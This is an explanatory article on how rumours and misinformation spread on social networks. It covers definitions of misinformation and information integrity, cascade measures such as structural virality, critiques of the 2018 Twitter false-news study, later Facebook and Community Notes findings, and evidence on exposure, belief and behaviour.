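# Rumour spread in social networks: how it is measured, modelled and simulated with AI

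## Rumour, misinformation and information integrity: the basic terms

A rumour is a claim that passes from person to person and may be true, false or not yet known to be either. In the 1960s, mathematicians began to describe the spread of rumours with equations adapted from models of infectious disease. On a social network such as Facebook, X or Weibo, each retelling leaves at least a partial record, which researchers use to study how claims travel. Some researchers now simulate whole populations of users, with an AI system writing their posts. Much of the work has a practical motive, because false rumours may reduce what people can learn from public sources, and platforms and governments want to know which measures would slow these rumours.

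### What kind of claim is it?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the people who share it. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread to deceive. False news usually means misinformation in the form of a report about events, though some researchers use the term more broadly. In their 2018 study of Twitter, Vosoughi and colleagues applied it to any claim that fact-checkers had ruled false. The word "rumour" describes how a claim travels, so a rumour can also be any of these.

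International bodies use "misinformation" more narrowly. In *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), the United Nations reserved it for falsehoods that people spread in good faith, and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) uses it in much the same way. Within the UN, definitions differ on intent. The Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression counts something as disinformation only if people spread it intentionally to cause serious social harm, while UNESCO considers the harm the content can do, regardless of motive. The wider sense of "misinformation" is easier to work with, because a record of who posted what seldom shows intent. Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, also allow that disinformation can count as a kind of misinformation.

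The definitions are hard to apply in some cases. Suppose factory workers spread word that their plant will close. Management denies it, but the plant closes a month later. The workers' claim was a rumour throughout and never misinformation, while the denial was misinformation. A study that used the official denial as its standard of truth would have misclassified both.

A true statistic can mislead. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 900 are vaccinated against a disease, and ten vaccinated and ten unvaccinated people end up in hospital with it. "Half the patients had been vaccinated" is correct, but it suggests that the vaccine does nothing, when one in ten of the unvaccinated fell seriously ill and only one in ninety of the vaccinated did. Bourbon and Murimi give examples without numbers, such as an unaltered photograph that suggests something untrue, or a government statement that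 describes a brutal crackdown as a return to law and order. A fact-checker who checks only for literal accuracy may pass all of these.

A false claim shared in good faith is misinformation. Suppose a man who sells a herb writes a message saying it cures flu, knowing that it doesn't. His post is disinformation, because he intends to deceive. If a woman believes the message and forwards it to her sister, she is sharing misinformation, even though the text is identical. The category depends on the intent of the person sharing, which nobody can determine from the text alone. The United Nations describes how deliberate lies enter public discussion and people then repeat them unwittingly, and it acknowledges that the two categories can be hard to distinguish in practice.

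Some claims are impossible to check, at least for now. One of Bourbon and Murimi's examples is an economist's forecast that inflation will wipe out half the population of the United States, which is wildly improbable but not yet false. Other claims, such as the first reports of a dam failure during a flood, can be checked later. The OECD's definitions cover content that is "verifiably" false or misleading, so they leave out claims that no one can test. Such a claim is best labelled "unverified", with a date, because its status may change within hours.

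### Information integrity

The phrase "information integrity" comes from computing, where information security specialists used it in the late twentieth century for the quality of records in a closed system such as a company database (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity*, 2026). The United Nations applied almost the same criteria to public life in 2023, when it defined information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". A year later, its *Global Principles* used much broader wording, describing "a pluralistic information space" that champions human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. The OECD's December 2024 text describes information integrity as the result of an environment in which people can find sources that are "accurate, reliable, evidence-based, and plural", encounter a range of ideas, make informed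 choices and exercise their rights more fully. *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of a UN News report, puts it more plainly as ensuring that reliable and accurate information is available to all.

For the study of rumours, it is enough to define information integrity as the accuracy, reliability and checkability of the information a public depends on. A claim is checkable if a reader who doubts it can trace it to the evidence.

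Information integrity differs from the truth of single posts. A local news page could carry twenty accurate reports of burglaries by members of one minority and leave out every burglary by anyone else. Each post would be true, but a regular reader would end up with a false idea of who commits burglary. Conversely, a false post may do little lasting damage in a town where people trust the local hospital and the hospital publishes the evidence against it within the hour. Yadav and colleagues observe that the right controls can secure accuracy in a company's system, whereas among the public it also matters who made a correction, how they made it and how the audience received it. A count of false posts is therefore a poor measure of damage to information integrity, and separate evidence is needed to show whether exposure to false rumours changes what people believe.

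Yadav and colleagues also found that the term is defined inconsistently. Of the 48 documents they reviewed that used it, 30 offered a definition, with 36 criteria among them. Many of the definitions, including the OECD's and the later UN one, do not distinguish the quality of information from the benefits that should follow from it, such as informed choices. Yadav and colleagues want to separate these two from each other and from the system through which information flows.

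The looseness of these terms has political consequences. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about human rights and digital technologies that had previously passed by consensus. This time 169 states voted in favour, three voted against (the United States, Argentina and Paraguay) and four abstained. ISHR, a human rights organisation, welcomed the text. C-Fam, an American advocacy group, sets out the opponents' case in *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*. It objects that the resolution endorses the UN's *Global Principles*, which it regards as a blueprint for censorship. The group argues that because no international definition of disinformation exists, those who apply the label can use it against legitimate opinions on migration, climate or abortion. "Censorship" is C-Fam's own word for what the text requires; the passages of the draft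 quoted in its *Clash Over Censorship at UN* concern countering disinformation and the ranking systems that amplify it. Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, made a milder version of the objection in May 2026. According to Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin's balance of free speech* (2026), she considers free speech compatible with efforts against disinformation but does not want "a centralized thumb on the scale".

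People who use the term accept much of this criticism. The United Nations wrote in 2023 that many states and political figures had used alleged concerns over information integrity as a pretext to restrict access to information and to target journalists and opponents. It says that any restriction on speech must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The *Global Principles* add that restrictions should be exceptional and that states should refrain from shutting down the internet. The OECD says that policy should not lead to greater government control of information, and recommends measures such as media literacy and more openness from platforms.

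That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the texts call for censorship, but a weaker one to the worry about misuse, because a government can adopt the vocabulary and ignore the limits. Yadav and colleagues, who want the term to succeed, expect unclear wording to invite such misuse in countries that are moving towards authoritarian rule. They also fear that "information integrity" will become another name for the fight against disinformation, and current usage partly supports this fear. *The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity* (Thicknesse, 2026), a British statement to the UN, does not define the term and devotes two of its three calls for action to disinformation. A narrow definition based on accuracy and evidence is probably harder to abuse than one that includes peaceful societies, though somebody still has to judge what is accurate.

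### Accounts, ties and feeds

A social network consists of accounts and the ties between them. Mathematicians call the accounts nodes and the ties edges. On X, a tie has a direction. If Ana follows Ben but he does not follow her, his posts may reach her through that tie, but hers will not reach him through it. A Facebook friendship runs both ways. Most accounts have a modest number of followers, and a few have millions. An account may be run by a person, a company or software, and one run by software is called a bot.

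The feed is the list of posts that users see when they open the app. A reshare (called a repost, retweet or share on some platforms) takes one tap and passes someone else's post on to the user's own followers, usually with the original author's name attached. Researchers use the term "cascade" for an original post and the unbroken chain of reshares that descends from it.

Early feeds mostly showed the newest posts first, but most large platforms now rank posts. The software estimates how likely the user is to click on, reply to, reshare or keep watching each post, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. As a result, users can see posts from strangers and miss posts from friends. The United Nations links ranking to advertising revenue, because platforms earn more when users stay longer, and inaccurate or hateful material that stirs strong emotion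 often holds their attention best. The OECD is concerned that recommender systems can spread disinformation faster, more widely and to more precisely targeted people. Ranking also makes rumours harder to measure, because a connection between two accounts no longer shows that a post passed from one to the other.

A simulation is a computer program that contains an artificial population and rules for what each member does when it encounters a claim. The program runs step by step, and the researcher watches how far the claim spreads. The researcher can then change a single rule, for example by adding a delay before every reshare, and run the same rumour again, which is impossible with a real town. In some recent simulations, a large language model replaces the rules. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes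 next, so it can write a plausible reply to almost any request. The researcher gives it a description of a person and a feed, and asks what that person would do.

### One rumour from first post to correction

An invented example shows what can be measured. Dana, who lives in the town of Tarnley, turns on her kitchen tap at ten past seven on a Tuesday morning and the water runs brown. She has already seen two water company vans parked by the reservoir. She posts to her 180 followers: "Tap water's brown and there are vans at the reservoir. Something's got in. Don't drink it."

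A researcher must first decide whether the post is true, but it contains several claims. It is true that the water is brown and the vans are there. The claim that something has got into the reservoir is a guess, which nobody can confirm or refute at ten past seven. The advice is neither true nor false, though it is quite sensible given what Dana knows.

Her neighbour Imran reshares the post. Lucy, a radio presenter with 40,000 followers, sees it because of Imran and reshares it too. The researcher needs the path the post took, but the platform's record lists both as reshares of Dana's post and doesn't show that Lucy saw it through Imran. Then a father shares a screenshot in a private chat for parents, where another parent retypes the warning and posts it publicly. The record now holds two posts with no visible connection.

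The platform's ranking software showed Lucy's post to 9,000 of her 40,000 followers and to 3,000 people who follow nobody in the story. The platform has these figures, but an outsider would probably estimate the audience from Lucy's follower count and get a number more than three times too high. Even the platform cannot tell who read the post and who scrolled past.

By noon 300 people have reshared the warning. Some are frightened. Others add "is this true?", and Imran privately thinks it is nonsense but passed it on just in case. A firm that sells water filters copies the warning word for word above a link to its shop. The firm has tested the water and found it harmless, so that one post is disinformation. None of these posts shows who believed the claim, and Bourbon and Murimi make the same point about data on the spread of information in general. To find out, researchers have to ask people,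 but some residents may first hear of poison in the reservoir from the survey question.

At two o'clock on Tuesday, the supermarket runs out of bottled water. A public authority would care most about behaviour like this, but the heat may explain it, since Tuesday is also the hottest day of the month. The researcher needs a comparison, perhaps sales in a nearby town with the same weather and no rumour.

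The water company publishes its laboratory results at half past three. Repairs to a pipe had stirred up iron deposits, the water is discoloured but safe, and nothing has got into the reservoir. The researcher can only now mark Dana's guess as false. Dana deletes her post and shares the results instead, as does Lucy. Anyone who had not saved a copy of the post can no longer trace the rumour back to its start. The researcher has to measure the correction's path and audience separately, and it reaches only 2,000 of the 12,000 people who saw the warning. On Wednesday the supermarket runs out of water again. The researcher cannot tell from its sales figures whether the buyers missed the correction, saw it but distrusted the company, or bought water because of the heat.

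## Cascades: does false news spread further than true news?

The Tarnley warning spread in three separate cascades: Dana's post with its reshares, the version a parent retyped, and the copy the filter firm put above its link. Researchers who ask whether false news spreads further than true news usually compare single cascades rather than whole rumours, and this choice affects the answer. They describe each cascade with four measures.

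Size is the number of accounts in the cascade, including the original poster. (Some researchers count only the reshares, which gives one fewer.) Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reshares. Maximum breadth is the largest number of accounts at any one depth. A large cascade may be a broadcast, in which thousands of people reshare directly from one famous account, or it may have passed from person to person. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a single number to tell these apart. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the cascade:

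$$\nu(T)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of accounts in the cascade *T*, and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of steps on the shortest path between accounts *i* and *j*.

If Ana posts something and four people reshare it directly from her, the cascade is a star. Its five accounts make ten pairs. Ana is one step from each of the other four accounts, and the remaining six pairs are two steps apart, through Ana. The distances total 16, so the average is 1.6. If Ben instead reshares from Ana, Carla from Ben, Deniz from Carla and Eve from Deniz, the cascade is a chain. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart, and Ana and Eve are four steps apart. The distances total 20, so the average is 2.0. The two averages are close because there are so few accounts, but the gap widens quickly as cascades grow.

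| Cascade | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 5 accounts | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Chain of 5 accounts | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Star of 100 accounts | 1 | 99 | 1.98 |
| Chain of 100 accounts | 99 | 1 | 33.67 |

A star's structural virality never exceeds 2, however large the star gets. Depth is a poorer guide, because one long chain of reshares is enough to make a huge broadcast look deep. Structural virality can mislead too. Goel and colleagues admit that two broadcasts joined by a long chain would score high, though few people would call that viral.

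They measured the structural virality of roughly a billion cascades of links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade contained 1.3 accounts, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Even among picture and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3. News cascades had higher medians, about 3 at 100 reposts and just under 8 at 3,000. Most posts are therefore barely shared, and those that "go viral" in the everyday sense usually spread through a few large broadcasts. The cascade shapes are estimates, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

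### The 2018 study of Twitter

Most of the later debate responds to *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study covers about 126,000 cascades from Twitter's launch in 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted claims more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, judged the claims and agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time.

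False cascades were larger, deeper, broader and more structurally viral than true ones in every subject category, and the gap was widest for politics. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, counting only those who tweeted or retweeted them, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Many more people will have seen the claims. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. People tend to quote the sixfold figure, but it must describe a small and unusual group of true claims, because so few got past 1,000 people.

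Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less, had newer accounts and were less likely to have a verified badge, so bigger audiences don't explain why false news spread further. After allowing for these characteristics of the original poster, the researchers estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth.

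Vosoughi and colleagues then tested whether novelty might explain the difference. For about 5,000 users who had spread rumours, they drew a random sample of some 25,000 tweets that those users had been exposed to in the 60 days before retweeting. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They counted a rumour as more novel the more its mixture differed from those of the tweets the user had recently been exposed to. False rumours were more novel on all three distance measures they tried. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. This fits the idea that people pass on what is new to them, but the researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets. False rumours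 may well differ from true ones in other ways, such as how simple or alarming they are.

Bots did not explain the gap either. The main analysis left out accounts that a detection program had classed as bots. When the researchers included them, true and false news both spread faster by roughly the same amount, so the gap remained. A second detection program gave the same result. Vosoughi and colleagues conclude that humans are responsible for the difference, which is reasonable if the programs caught most of the bots. The data cover 2006 to 2017, so the finding may not hold for newer bots.

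### How posts entered the sample

The data were narrower than the abstract's description of them as all the verified true and false news stories on Twitter. The researchers searched for English-language replies that linked to one of the six fact-checking sites, then collected the tweet each reply answered and all of that tweet's retweets. The sample therefore excludes posts that nobody answered with such a link.

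Selecting cascades by replies that link to fact-checks mostly affects the true side of the comparison. Hardly anyone responds to a football result or a report of a budget vote with a link to Snopes, so ordinary accurate news is almost absent. The true cascades are claims that somebody doubted and that turned out to be right. The study therefore compares false rumours with true rumours. It can't show whether false rumours spread further than news in general, or how much of what people share is false.

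Selecting posts that attracted a fact-check link could also create a difference in size where none exists. For example, 1,000 true posts and 1,000 false ones might be equally popular, with 900 posts in each group getting 10 retweets and 100 getting 1,000, an average of 109. Small posts of either kind might have a 1% chance of attracting a link, while large true posts have a 10% chance and large false posts a 30% chance, because people are keener to correct a popular falsehood than to confirm a popular truth. The sample would then contain nine small and ten large true posts, averaging 531 retweets, and nine small and thirty large false posts, averaging 772, so false posts would wrongly appear more popular. Different chances could produce the opposite error, and nobody can tell the direction of the bias from the sample alone.

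Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated the problem and built a second sample without the fact-checkers. Their rumour-detection program searched 3 million English-language tweets from 2016. Three students independently investigated the claims it found, discarding any that the six sites had already covered. The students agreed about the truth of the claims in 90% of the 13,240 cascades. False rumours again spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly. This is the best evidence that fact-checkers' choices did not produce the result. But the program was designed to find rumours, so ordinary news was probably scarce in this sample as well.

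Counting by cascade can also understate the spread of a story that many people post independently. In the main data, a larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. If 5,000 people each post the same accurate story from a newspaper's website and get two retweets apiece, the data will contain 5,000 tiny cascades, although 15,000 people have passed the story on. A false claim that 3,000 people spread in a single cascade will seem to have spread much further.

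In 2014 Friggeri and colleagues examined about 4,000 rumours on Facebook and found that true ones had more shares per rumour, with little difference in cascade depth. Vosoughi and colleagues mention this study in a note and call it important but not definitive, because its sample was smaller, it predates the rise of false news after 2013, and more shares per rumour need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. Their last reason is correct, but deeper and faster cascades also need not mean more total shares of a claim.

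### Comparing cascades of equal size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones just because they contain more accounts, so the four measures are not independent evidence. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, drew subsamples from the same Twitter data in which the true and false cascades had identical sizes. Almost all the differences in shape disappeared. False cascades were deeper, broader and more structurally viral because they were bigger.

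The method can find real differences. When Juul and Ugander applied it to the petitions, news, pictures and videos that Goel and colleagues had studied, the differences in shape between these types of content remained.

To interpret the result, they turned to simple models in which a claim spreads like a disease. One number, the infectiousness R₀, sets how many others each sharer passes the claim to on average while the audience is still unlimited. In one such model, everyone who is currently sharing may either recruit a new person or stop. The probability that the next event is a recruitment is *p* = R₀/(1 + R₀), and the probability that it is someone stopping is 1 − *p*. Both the five-account star and the five-account chain need exactly four recruitments and five stops. The probability of either therefore contains the factor

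$$p^{4}(1-p)^{5}$$

multiplied by a number that depends on who recruited whom and in what order, but not on R₀. Raising R₀ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the star about 27% more likely, and the chain more likely by exactly the same 27%. Greater infectiousness produces more large cascades, but among cascades of any given size the mix of shapes stays the same. Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of lecture slides, shows that two different models of contagion both behave in this way, whereas cascades from one model do not match those from the other.

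The Twitter data suggest that true and false claims spread by the same mechanism, but that false claims were more infectious. People were more willing to pass on false claims, which then travelled by much the same routes as true ones. Other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

If it is right, the shape of a cascade is nearly useless for spotting false news. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports that the researchers could not tell a true story from a false one by how they had spread when each had reached 100 people. A program trained on cascades of all sizes might still do better than chance, because larger cascades in this sample are more likely to be false. But it would only have learned to use size as a clue, so it would have to wait for a post to become popular, and it would fail on any sample in which the true posts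 have the larger cascades.

In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) modelled resharing in 126,301 Twitter cascades, accounting for differences between users and between cascades. Sharing fell as a rumour aged, and fell more steeply for false rumours. It also fell with each further step from the original post, but less steeply for false ones. They read the second pattern as herding, in which users copy earlier sharers instead of collectively filtering out the falsehood. If false rumours do keep more of their appeal at depth, then infectiousness isn't fixed, and false cascades should be slightly deeper than true ones of equal size. Any such effect must be small, given how little difference Juul and Ugander found. Herding is also only one explanation, since a rumour that has travelled ten steps may have reached people who were already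 inclined to believe it.

### Later samples and other platforms

There is good evidence that, among disputed claims on Twitter up to 2017, false ones spread further than true ones when the comparison is between cascades. This does not hold in general. Several later studies found the reverse, although most of them have selection problems at least as serious as those of the 2018 study.

Twitter's Birdwatch pilot, since renamed Community Notes, let volunteers write notes on tweets they considered misleading or not misleading. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, collected 15,256 such tweets from January 2021 to February 2022. Tweets judged misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, and those judged not misleading averaged 2,478. After adjusting for the author's follower count and similar factors, the misleading tweets received about 37%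 fewer retweets. Satire and manipulated media were exceptions and spread more widely. Very few users outside the pilot saw the notes, so the notes can hardly have slowed the misleading tweets.

Volunteers and professional fact-checkers choose different posts to check. The accounts that posted the Birdwatch tweets had about 40 times as many followers as those in the 2018 data, and 49% of them had verified badges, compared with 2% in the earlier data. Only 872 of the tweets were judged "not misleading". People seldom write a note to say that a tweet is fine, and when they do, the tweet is probably prominent and under attack. Drolsbach and Pröllochs don't claim that their sample is more representative than the earlier one, and it clearly isn't a sample of ordinary true posts. The verdicts are also rougher, since each came from the first volunteer to write a note. Seven people who reviewed 300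 of the notes agreed at least somewhat with 73% of them.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) reports that the gap persisted as the programme grew, with misleading tweets again receiving fewer retweets and likes. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) reports that, among misleading posts in the pilot data, those that were easy to believe spread more widely and those that seemed harmful spread less widely.

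Some evidence from outside the United States does suggest that false news spreads further. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* reports that in 60 million tweets about French politics around the 2017 presidential election, fake stories received an average of 27.3 shares each and debunking articles 7.12. But debunking articles are not typical of true news, because they mainly interest people who have already seen the false story. The fake links were also rare, with 4,888 shares in total, or fewer than one in 10,000 tweets. True stories may also do better when measured by audience instead of retweets. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* estimates that popular true articles gained far more exposure than false ones among users likely to believe them.

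The largest study, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), examined about a billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The team included researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner, and had the platform's record of whose reshare button each person had clicked, so it did not have to infer the reshare chains. About 12.1 million posts had at least 100 reshares, and Meta's fact-checking partners had rated about 114,000 of these false. The false ones averaged 682 reshares, against 919 for all large cascades, and grew more slowly, both of which contradict the 2018 pattern. Even at equal size, the false cascades were on average deeper and more structurally viral, which is not what Juul and Ugander found on Twitter.

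González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the long, narrow shape of false cascades to Facebook's rules. Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, but not of ordinary users who did so. Pages, which can have millions of followers, started most of the large cascades overall, but users, who can have at most 5,000 friends, started 89% of the false ones. False claims therefore had to travel through long chains of friends. A long, narrow cascade was some evidence of falsehood on Facebook in 2020, but that link could have disappeared if Facebook had changed its penalties.

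The slower growth is harder to interpret. Facebook demoted posts that its partners had rated false, and this alone might explain it. False posts were also compared with posts of every kind, which averaged 919 reshares, rather than with true news, because the partners had rated only about 2,000 large cascades true. Political posts averaged 697 reshares, hardly more than the false ones, so false posts are similar to other political posts, at least in size.

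On platforms that rank the feed, a post's infectiousness depends on the ranking software as well as on human taste. If viewers are equally likely to reshare two posts but the software shows one to twice as many people, that post will get about twice as many reshares. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, looked for such an effect in the ranking code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. The code scores a post by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Li and Gao compared tweets with the same total engagement in a collection of posts about the 2024 US election. Replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. They argue that because the score is a sum, quick reactions can make up for missing replies, so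 low-credibility posts get more exposure than they would if the ranking required replies.

That is a comparison with a different ranking rule, so it doesn't show that X favoured false posts over true ones. If the predictions matched those proportions, a post with 33 replies and 67 retweets would score about 513, while a more credible one with 46 replies and 54 retweets would score 675 and rank higher. X has since cut the weight of a reply to 5. Li and Gao note that low-credibility tweets do not necessarily receive more engagement overall. They judged each post by the source it linked to, so they did not test whether individual claims were true.

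Some simulation designers still treat the 2018 result as a fact about human behaviour that their artificial users should reproduce. *MOSAIC* (2025), whose artificial users did not reproduce it, reports this as a contradiction of established findings. Given the results from Birdwatch and Facebook, a simulation in which false news spreads no further than true news is not necessarily wrong.

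## Harm: does exposure to false rumours change beliefs and behaviour?

A false rumour can travel a long way and do no damage, because the people who see it may ignore it, laugh at it or look it up. Anyone who treats false rumours as a threat is therefore relying on more than evidence of spread. The full argument has five premises:

1. False rumours reach many people.
2. A good share of those people believe them.
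3. People who believe them act differently as a result.
4. Social networks cause some of this, and do not merely carry rumours that would have spread anyway.
5. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video on request, makes all of it worse.

If all five premises are true, slowing false rumours on social networks would prevent real harm, and the need to do so is growing. If any of the first three is false, there is no harm to prevent. If social networks were only a channel, changing their rules would achieve little, because the same claims would travel by television, private message or word of mouth. The argument does not depend on the premise about AI, which only makes the matter more urgent.

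### How many people see false rumours and believe them?

Most posts reach almost nobody. Among the tweets about the 2024 US election that Li and Gao analysed, the median tweet appeared on a screen 17 times and drew no replies or retweets. Any harm from rumours must therefore come from the few that become popular, unless many small ones add up.

Tokita and colleagues estimated the audience for popular stories in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (2024). Between November 2019 and February 2020 they collected 139 articles, taking the day's most popular one from each of five news streams that together covered mainstream and fringe sources on the left and right. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article, and its label was their most common rating. By this measure, 102 articles were true and 37 were false or misleading.

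To learn who would believe each article while it was still circulating, the researchers asked a panel of about 90 Americans to judge it within 48 hours of publication. Each person read three of the day's five articles and rated each one as true, false/misleading, or impossible to determine. In all, 5,072 people gave 13,582 ratings. The team also identified everyone who shared a link to the article on Twitter within a week, along with all their followers, and estimated each user's political position mainly from the accounts that user followed.

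They then combined the two sources. For article *j*, let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of exposed users in ideological group *i*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* the proportion of survey respondents in the same group who believed the article. The number of receptive users, who were exposed and would probably believe it, is

$$r_j=\sum_i x_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

If an article reaches 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives in the survey believe it, the estimate is 40 + 10 = 50 receptive users. The table shows the totals that Tokita and colleagues reported, with the averages and percentages calculated from them.

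| | 37 false or misleading articles | 102 true articles |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 16.5 million | 492 million |
| Receptive exposures | 5.8 million | 375 million |
| Exposures per article | 446,000 | 4.8 million |
| Receptive exposures per article | 157,000 | 3.7 million |
| Receptive share of exposures | 35% | 76% |

The totals make the gap look about 65-fold, but there were nearly three times as many true articles. Per article, the true ones had about 23 times as many receptive exposures. That is still a huge difference, and it comes partly from larger audiences and partly from a higher rate of belief. On the other hand, 157,000 is a lot of people to be inclined to believe a typical popular falsehood. (The same person can count once for each article, so 5.8 million exposures means fewer than 5.8 million people.)

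All of these numbers are upper bounds. Twitter did not release data on who saw what, so the researchers assumed that everyone who followed a sharer eventually saw the article, which they knew was false. In the Tarnley example, this method would have counted all 40,000 of Lucy's followers when only 9,000 saw her post. An error of that size means that nobody should quote 5.8 million as a count of people misled, but it would not overturn a 23-fold gap unless it were far worse for true articles than for false ones.

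The belief rates are uncertain too. The formula treats all users with the same politics alike, but a conservative who follows a fringe website probably trusts it more than a conservative on a survey panel does, so 35% may be too low. It may also be too high, because survey respondents had to read an article and judge it, while someone scrolling through a feed may form no opinion. Nobody measured whether people changed their minds, and some receptive users will have held the belief before the article appeared.

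Most of the users who saw the false articles had fairly moderate politics, but the receptive ones were disproportionately at the extremes. Receptive users also tended to see the articles early, with the average false article reaching half of its receptive audience within three hours. Of the users exposed in the first hour, 43% were receptive, and this fell to 38% by the twenty-fourth hour. A correction issued the next day therefore comes after most receptive users have seen the article, which is why the timing of platform measures matters so much in Tokita and colleagues' later simulations.

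### Averages and heavy consumers

A small share of users accounts for most of the sharing of fake news on Twitter and most of the exposure to it. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 1% of the registered voters studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and that 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found a similar concentration of sharing in 2020, when 2,107 people in a panel of 664,391 voters posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The researchers defined these as sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial checks. Like Li and Gao, they judged sources instead of individual claims.

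These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. At most about 7% were bots, and the group's posting times were similar to those of other users. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, so the simplest explanation is that they retweeted by hand very often.

About 5.2% of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. But even for those followers, only 4.1% of the political news shared by their network came from fake news sources, compared with 1.7% for the average panel member. For most people on Twitter in 2020, fake news was a small part of the political news they read, which was itself probably a small part of everything they read, though a few people encountered fake news routinely.

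Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports much higher figures for posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Professional fact-checkers examined 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. They judged about 25% of the TikTok sample to be false or misleading, up from about 20% in spring 2025. The share was about 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

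These figures cover only posts that the researchers found by searching for keywords on five subjects where falsehoods are common: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They do not mean that a quarter of what people see on TikTok is false. If one TikTok view in ten concerned these subjects, a rate of 25% would come to 2.5% of all views. Half of the keywords were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam", so a more neutral list might have given a lower rate. The figures are more useful for comparing platforms, or for judging what someone who gets health news from TikTok can expect to see.

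Science Feedback also found that accounts on X that repeatedly posted falsehoods got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following, up from about four times in the spring. Engagement includes mockery and rebuttal, so this is evidence that the posts drew attention but not that people believed them.

Popular false claims reach many people, and a small group of heavy consumers sees many false claims. The average user does not, at least on the platforms and in the years that researchers have been able to study closely.

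### Does belief change what people do?

The cleanest test is to show some people a false claim and others something harmless, then compare what the two groups intend to do. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reviews such experiments. In one, five social media posts with false claims about the COVID-19 vaccine slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. Other experiments had mixed results, and the statement concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

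Exposure to false rumours may sometimes have no effect. In the experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who read false anti-vaccine headlines reported slightly stronger intentions to get vaccinated than the control group. The difference was probably noise, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, moderately favoured no effect.

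Surveys tend to find much stronger links. *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania* reports large differences in willingness to vaccinate between people who accept false claims about vaccines and people who reject them, and attributes these differences to misinformation. But a person who already distrusts doctors may refuse a vaccine and also agree with any negative claim about it in a questionnaire. The survey can't distinguish that person from someone who was persuaded by a rumour.

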